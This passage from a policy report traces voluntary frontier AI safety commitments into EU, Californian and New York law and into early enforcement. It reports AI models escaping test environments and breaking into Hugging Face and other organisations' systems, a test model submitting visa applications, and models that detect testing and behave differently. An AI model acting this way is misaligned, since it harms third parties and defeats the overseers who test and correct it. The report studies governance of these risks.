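This is much more precise than the White House text, and it has a deadline. But each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". Companies may also change their approach to any of the commitments, as long as they publish the change and their reasons.

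The Seoul text also repeats all eight White House commitments, in the same order and often in the same words. Zhipu in China, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Naver in South Korea thus accepted a list written for American companies. This is clear evidence that the Seoul text borrowed from the White House one, but both were voluntary.

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes several people who expected law to follow. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, said the commitments helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

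### Who published a framework

Four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed on 7 February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported, which brought the total to 20. The following month METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies. METR is a non-profit that tests frontier models. Its list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still had twelve in December 2025:

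| Position in December 2025 | First 16 signatories | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Nothing published | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | MiniMax, 01.AI |

IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on a user's device. The total stayed steady, which suggests that companies either published by about the deadline or not at all.

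Mistral, the French developer, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users decide which safety controls to add (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). That may explain some of Mistral's low score, but not its lack of a framework, since Meta also released open models and published one.

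Whether the published frameworks fulfilled the promise is disputed. The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks companies' promises, found a few days after the Paris summit that most signatories had not met every part of the commitment. It named Meta and xAI, which had published documents, as well as Mistral, so it did not think publishing a document was enough.

### What the frameworks contain

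A 2024 forum post, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, warned that a company could write a basically meaningless framework without anyone noticing. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) later scored all twelve frameworks and found their commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every competitor's best practice would have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%, so most companies could have improved a great deal by copying their rivals.

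The frameworks differ even on how bad an outcome has to be. The versions that the Future of Life Institute assessed in 2026 describe the harm they are meant to prevent as follows:

| Company and version | Harm |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism |
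| Anthropic, April 2026 | The most extreme risks, such as threats to human existence |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | "Severe harm", with no figure |
| Meta, April 2026 | Catastrophic outcomes described for each type of risk |

In principle, an attack that killed 500 people would exceed xAI's threshold but not OpenAI's. The Seoul text allows this difference because it required companies to set thresholds but did not specify what they should be.

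The institute's seven reviewers also asked who could stop a release. They found that OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisory group, and that Google DeepMind's framework is unclear about who has the authority to decide. Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment. The reviewers found no body at xAI responsible for applying its thresholds, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". Yet the previous November, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) had listed xAI's framework as substantially implemented. That status depended partly on companies' own survey answers, which shows that self-reporting can establish little.

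Testing also often comes late. According to the 2024 forum post, the Seoul commitments failed to mention internal deployment, meaning a company's use of a model by its own staff. OpenAI has since disclosed that outside testers finished some of their work only after a period of broad internal use. No other company in the index disclosed the order of testing and internal use. The Seoul text does not define deployment, so whether OpenAI broke the promise to assess a model before deploying it depends on whether internal use counts.

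The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios pointed out that several of its reviewers also favor such action, so its grades are best read as the opinions of informed critics. The reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C and Meta's a C-. Readers can check the reviewers' claims about changes in wording against the frameworks.

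### Weakening the promise to stop

Companies revise these documents often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 or later. Some revisions have strengthened the frameworks. Google DeepMind added manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and internal deployment to the risks it covers. Meta added loss of control, and Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months.

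Companies have weakened the promise to stop. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. According to the Future of Life Institute, version 3.0, released in February 2026, replaced this with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The reviewers found that Google DeepMind had in effect dropped its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had retreated from its own.

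Companies that gave a reason cited competition. A developer that stops alone loses customers and researchers, and a less careful rival may build the dangerous capability anyway. The argument is reasonable, but it was just as true in 2024, when these companies promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy such a model. That promise makes no exception for what competitors do.

Whether the changes broke the Seoul commitments depends on how strictly one reads the text. On a strict reading, a company that goes ahead because its rivals do has abandoned the central promise. But the text can also be read to allow signatories to change their approach if they explain themselves publicly. No court or committee has the power to settle the question. Consumer-protection law offers little help either, because these companies changed their policies openly.

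By the middle of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had expressed support for a pause. All three said that well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None offered to go first or defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

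### Common practice or competition

The evidence that the commitments changed what companies did is strongest for the publication of frameworks. Before Seoul, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the 16 signatories had a framework of this kind. Within about ten months, seven of the other thirteen had one, though no law yet required it. Magic and Nvidia also had frameworks within weeks of signing. Some of these companies might have written one eventually, but the summit's deadline is the best explanation for so many doing so by early 2025. Anthropic had started the practice eight months before the summit, and the deadline applied to companies that had until then ignored it.

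The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in July 2023, helped to spread safety frameworks by publishing guidance on putting them into effect. Its six members at the end of 2024 were also the six highest scorers in the study by Wang and colleagues. Membership may have improved their practices, but these companies also had the most money for safety teams and the most reason to expect regulation.

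The evidence that competition erodes commitments is strongest for the promise to stop, which companies have qualified. That promise is also by far the most expensive to keep, since withholding a finished model could cost billions of dollars. Companies have kept their promise to write a framework, which takes a few months of staff time and may reassure customers.

The Seoul commitments were in part an attempt to solve this problem, because companies that all make the same promise at once have less reason to fear acting alone. This works only if each company has some assurance that the others will comply. But six of the 20 signatories had published nothing by the end of 2025, and nobody had the job of inspecting the rest, so a company that wanted to keep its promise had no reliable way of knowing whether its rivals were keeping theirs. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.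 They and Zhipu did sign a separate set of Chinese commitments, which one of the index's reviewers dismissed as generic.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and calls voluntary commitments the weakest in design, though they are the ones operating for the most capable systems. It borrows a definition of accountability with three parts: outsiders can observe what a company does, some body can make the company justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. The frameworks partly provide the first, and critics have used them to show exactly which promises changed. Observation may become harder, because recent models can detect when someone is testing them and behave differently. A company could then report in good faith that a model is below a threshold the model has crossed.

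## Laws that made frontier safety commitments enforceable

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law that makes AI developers do some of what they promised in 2023 and 2024. The American laws require a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but let the developer decide how strict the framework is. The EU's law is stricter because a regulator can find a company's precautions inadequate.

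| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California |
| Main duties | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a framework, report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | Similar, but incidents within 72 hours, plus registration |
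| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Enforcer | The European Commission's AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office |
| In force | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### The EU's general duty and its detailed code

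The AI Act's strictest rules for model developers apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

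The Act sets out these duties briefly, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the detail. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show compliance another way. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed. Meta declined in 2025, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. In most of the earlier cases a statute followed soft law, but here legislators passed a general duty and relied on a non-binding text to spell it out.

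The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk and have a model withdrawn from the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover. The office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its powers if those are not enough.

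The EU has since delayed other parts of the Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

The AI Office may not have enough staff to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a group that campaigns for full enforcement. The report found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office may, however, get more time for its cases. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft procedure under which any of six investigative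 steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a total of ten years.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. As Goodwin (2025) recounts, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must:

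- write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, covering ten subjects such as capability thresholds, outside testing and the security of model weights;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months;
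- make no materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following its framework.

Frontier developers with less revenue have lighter duties. They must publish basic information about each new model and, like the large developers, report critical safety incidents. But the penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that ignores these duties faces no fine under the Act.

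The Act also defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can also count, under certain conditions. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers but injured nobody might therefore fall outside the duty to report.

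The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would face a maximum fine of $300 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025. That version required developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also prohibited them from deploying a model that would create such a risk.

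Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill's broad obligations were not specific enough. She signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to change it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the Act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of SB 53's definitions and its ten subjects for a framework. It is stricter in a few places. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject and report an incident within 72 hours. Large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contact details with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can fine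 a company $1,000 a day for failing to file, and can write rules requiring further reports.

The amendments dropped the duty to prevent unreasonable risk. In May 2026 State Senator Andrew Gounardes tried to restore something similar. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026) would require the new office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. The bill went to a committee. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York has not yet enforced it.

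### One duty in three texts

The safety framework is the promise that lawmakers took over most directly. The table follows it from Seoul to the Code and SB 53.

| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU Code of Practice, 2025 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Publish the framework | Give it to the AI Office; publish a summary where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Publish the framework, with limited redactions |
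| Thresholds | Company chooses | Company chooses, but must justify them | Company chooses, but the law defines catastrophic risk |
| If risks are too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | Do not proceed unless the risks are acceptable | No duty to stop |
| Internal use | Not mentioned | Covered | Covered |
| Changing the framework | Publish the change and the reasons | Tell the AI Office, with reasons | Publish the change and the reasons within 30 days |
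| Following it | Promised | Promised | Legally required |

The Code keeps the promise to stop but reduces what the public sees. A regulator now gets the full document, which is better for enforcement, but outside critics may get only a summary. California's SB 53 keeps publication and adds a legal duty to comply, but it leaves out the promise to stop. Instead, a company only has to explain how it reviews its safety measures when deciding whether to deploy a model.

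Under SB 53, a Californian company can still put a promise to stop in its framework, and the attorney general could sue if the company broke it. But the company can also remove the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification. The law was already in force when Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause in February 2026, and it did not prohibit the change.

This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer with a demanding framework has more ways to break the law than one with a modest framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 basically requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". That is slightly unfair, since the plan has to cover all ten subjects, but a company could cover each one with weak rules and still comply.

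In the EU a weak framework does not protect a company in the same way, because the Act itself requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. The AI Office can reject a signatory's thresholds or order further precautions, but its judgement will still depend heavily on what companies disclose. According to an open letter described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations, and the EU should build the capacity to check them.

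### Did the promises lead to the laws?

In the text of SB 53, California's legislators found that the major developers already wrote, used and published safety frameworks voluntarily, and called this an "industry best practice". They concluded that reporting had to be mandatory because not every developer's reporting was consistent and sufficient. New York's legislators repeated the passage almost word for word. None of the cloning statutes gives such direct evidence that voluntary commitments led to the law. The closest parallel is the Japanese panel that wanted a law to make the guidelines on embryo editing effective.

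In this passage, however, legislators credit the industry's practice and do not mention the Seoul summit. Three leading developers already had frameworks before the summit, so legislators could have written much the same sentence if it had never taken place. The summit probably helped by spreading the practice, which made it harder to argue that writing a framework was impractical.

SB 53 also had other sources. Its findings cite an expert group on frontier models that had published a report for the governor. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a committee amended the bill to include more of the group's recommendations. Both state laws also define an AI model in language very close to the OECD's 2023 definition, including the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives".

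The AI Act's duties cannot have come from Seoul, because EU governments gave the Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day that Britain and South Korea announced the companies' commitments. The Seoul commitments very likely did influence the Code of Practice, though the link is less explicit than in California. The Code appeared nearly fourteen months later and has the same main parts: a framework, thresholds set in advance and a promise not to proceed if the risks are too high. Article 56 of the Act directs the AI Office to take account of "international approaches" when it helps to draw up such codes, but does not name any. Yoshua Bengio, who had welcomed the Seoul promises, chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code.

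### The first enforcement cases

Two security incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the authorities in Europe and California their first major cases. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

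#### Europe

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

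The office has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the office found them insufficient. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

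Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (6 December 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It has fined neither company under these rules.

The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, and some lawyers think it does not. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the EU's rules would not cover a stage at which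 a developer may first discover that a model is dangerous. California's legislators avoided part of this problem by requiring the framework and the regular reports to the state to cover internal use.

#### California

The Midas Project, a campaign group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. In September the group alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). No court is known to have imposed a penalty under SB 53.

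In response to the Hugging Face incident, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in mid-November, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

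Deception and public nuisance (conduct that unreasonably endangers the community) were grounds for a lawsuit long before SB 53, so California could have sued on them even if it had never passed a law on frontier AI. They also let the state challenge the testing itself, whatever the company's framework says about it. The court has not yet decided whether the accusations are true.

### Enforcing a promise without a new law

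The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against any company that misleads consumers about something likely to affect their decisions, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A first offence usually leads to an order to stop, and a company that breaks the order can face heavy fines. Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises in 2012, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. An AI company that advertised a voluntary safety promise and did not keep it could likewise face an order, and then fines if it broke the order.

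The FTC is now investigating frontier developers. Duball noted reports in early October 2026 that its investigation was likely to escalate (*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Later that month, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). A subpoena compels a company to hand over evidence but does not accuse it of anything. The agency has not established that either company deceived anyone, or that a safety framework is the kind of statement consumers rely on.

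The Securities Act of 1933 gives investors a separate remedy. A company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement, and buyers can sue if it contains a materially false or misleading statement, generally without having to prove that the company knew it was false. Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, said in its amended filing that month that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. A company can be liable for misdescribing its safety policy to investors even if the policy is voluntary.

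Such a claim is difficult to win. Courts tend to dismiss vague statements of good intentions as too general for an investor to rely on, so a precise threshold creates more legal risk for a company than a promise to take safety seriously. Shareholders can recover only their own financial losses, so if a company broke its framework and the share price did not fall, they would have little to claim, however much danger the public had faced. No court is known to have held a frontier developer liable to investors for breaking its safety framework.

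SB 53 expressly prohibits large developers from making misleading statements about their compliance, which makes it easier to enforce their commitments by suing for deception. The attorney general does not have to show that a consumer or an investor relied on the statement. But the law excuses a statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time.

### Opposition and federal override

Two industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed SB 53, according to the analysis for the California State Assembly. Several technology associations and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill as written and sought amendments. The California Legislature lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as its sponsors. Steptoe notes that the final law is narrower than earlier proposals, which would have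 required outside audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI.

OpenAI had also opposed the law. In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI may have changed its mind, but it was also facing a state investigation and had an interest in appearing cooperative.

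The larger threat to the state laws comes from the federal government. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains.

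An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress would have to pass a law that displaces SB 53, or a court would have to find that it conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. New York's governor signed the RAISE amendments three months after the order, and SB 53 was still in force when OpenAI asked California to strengthen it. But California's legislators did prepare for a federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it allows the state to accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents.

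Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. Congress is therefore less likely to pass a law that simply cancels state rules. It could still offer the industry a bargain that replaces the state laws with one national standard. The requirements of that standard would then determine whether the voluntary commitments stayed enforceable.

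### Seoul governments without a frontier law

Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit but has no law on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the developers' agreement and has no statutory power to demand access. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the aim that July. Labour had also promised in its 2001 manifesto to ban human cloning, but it introduced a bill only after a court ruling made legislation urgent.

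South Korea, the other host, passed the AI Basic Act, which since January 2026 has required developers of systems trained above a computing threshold to assess and reduce risks, though the maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000. Canada, where the Seoul signatory Cohere is based, had an AI bill before Parliament, but it lapsed in January 2025.

Companies based in countries without such a law can still be subject to foreign ones. The AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is Californian and far above SB 53's revenue threshold. British users may therefore benefit from precautions that foreign laws require. But the British government has no equivalent power of its own to use if those laws weaken or a foreign regulator decides not to act.

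## The voluntary AI pledges of 2026

The United States has no federal counterpart to California's SB 53. Instead, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on safety controls on 29 September 2026, and in December the companies accepted dates for implementing it. Other new pledges came from a summit in New Delhi and from talks that King Charles III started in Scotland. Only the American agreement has deadlines, outside auditors and a named overseer, but it carries no penalty.

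### One agreement with two names

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the president's preferred term for AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports on the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. These are almost certainly the same document, since both reports describe four points that the same six companies accepted at the White House on the same day.

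The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Some reports list xAI in place of SpaceX, and *Donald Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Agreement With Awkward Misspelling* (Martinez, 2026) lists "SpaceXAI". SpaceX had taken over xAI earlier in the year, so all three names refer to the same signatory. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the first White House commitments in 2023, are not among the six.

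By Mascellino's account, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
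3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure problems get fixed.

The clause on hacking followed incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, whose models had reached beyond their test environments.

The four points cover who checks a company's precautions, but the company decides what those precautions are. They set no risk thresholds and omit the Seoul promise to withhold a model that is too dangerous, a promise several companies had already weakened. They go further than the Seoul text on oversight, since that text did not require an outside auditor or a board committee.

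### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the agreement was "morally binding". CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* also quotes a description of it as "almost like a constitution". The comparison is poor because courts enforce constitutions. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequence for a company that ignores the agreement. When asked about misuse of AI, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could act. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to punish a company for breaking a public promise.

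Outsiders can't check whether companies are complying with an earlier voluntary scheme because its terms, unlike those of the September agreement, are secret. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). On 9 September a coalition of advocates was still asking the president to publish the framework behind it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

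### Dates, auditors and an overseer

The agreement had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then accepted:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to check model safety | End of December 2026 |
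| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for its technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to examine compliance | End of January 2027 |

The last commitment is weaker than the others because each company only "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies accepted a deadline for hiring an auditor but, as Stan points out, none for finishing the audit. In September they agreed to meet regularly and develop safety standards together, so they may end up writing the criteria their own auditors apply.

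Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which wrote that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement" but called the agreement nonbinding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the deadlines as binding but says nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. "Binding" is therefore the wrong word. The deadlines may still have some legal effect, because a company that falsely told customers or investors it had hired an auditor could face a claim for deception.

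The task force itself, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, is the overseer. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the members. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the agreement. Emil Michael, a defence official, is building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems.

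In October the task force's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated. Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Neither the 2023 commitments nor the Seoul text gave any body this job. But the task force has only 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) dates the start of that period to 15 October, when the task force adopted its charter, so it ends in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the companies' last deadline. The harder work of reading audit reports and following up on their findings would come after that.

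### A start or a substitute

The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and committed to the measures either way. This acknowledgement is more tentative than the 2023 commitments, which were meant to last only until regulation replaced them, and it sets no timetable.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that "this is a start." The administration seems to want it to be more than that. Trump opposes federal AI legislation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance praised working with AI companies over regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The task force is supposed to prevent overregulation, according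 to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), and it discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". That report could support a bill later, but nobody has asked the advisers to draft one.

#### The case for the agreement

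Supporters can point to the speed of the pledges, since six competitors accepted the same terms in one day while Congress was deadlocked. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI, and that consensus was "elusive".

Johnson's argument is stronger against detailed technical rules than against a law containing the agreement's four points. A duty to hire an independent auditor, for example, does not go out of date when a company releases a new model.

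The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, partly approved of the framework. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" and sees a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Because Londono values the framework as self-regulation, his approval does not suggest that it will lead to law.

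David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued that existing law would already punish companies that neglect security. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done. An advocacy group and a law firm filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that it violated California's computer-fraud law. If they win, OpenAI will have to pay under existing law, as Sacks argued, but only after its models had entered another company's systems, as safety advocates object.

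#### The case against it

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the meeting let the government appear to listen to people's concerns while it kept to its view that regulation inhibits innovation. The timing somewhat supports Duffy's view. A Reuters/Ipsos survey published a week before the signing found that three-quarters of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and the midterm elections were five weeks away.

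Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of the House, welcomed independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency, not to the company's leaders. His objection is the most useful because it identifies a specific change that would make the agreement enforceable. Under the present terms, a board that receives a bad audit must make sure the company fixes the problem, but no regulator is automatically told if the board does nothing.

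For now, the agreement therefore works mainly as a substitute for federal law. It could become the kind of rival to binding rules that Shaffer and Pollack describe if its supporters use it to argue that states should stop legislating. But Democrats take control of Congress in January. LaCasse reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have recently published their views on regulation, and that Bill Gates has written to Congress proposing a law with a standalone AI regulator. If a bill copied the four points, the signatories would find it hard to argue that it was impractical. Trump could still veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers.

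### Principles without dates

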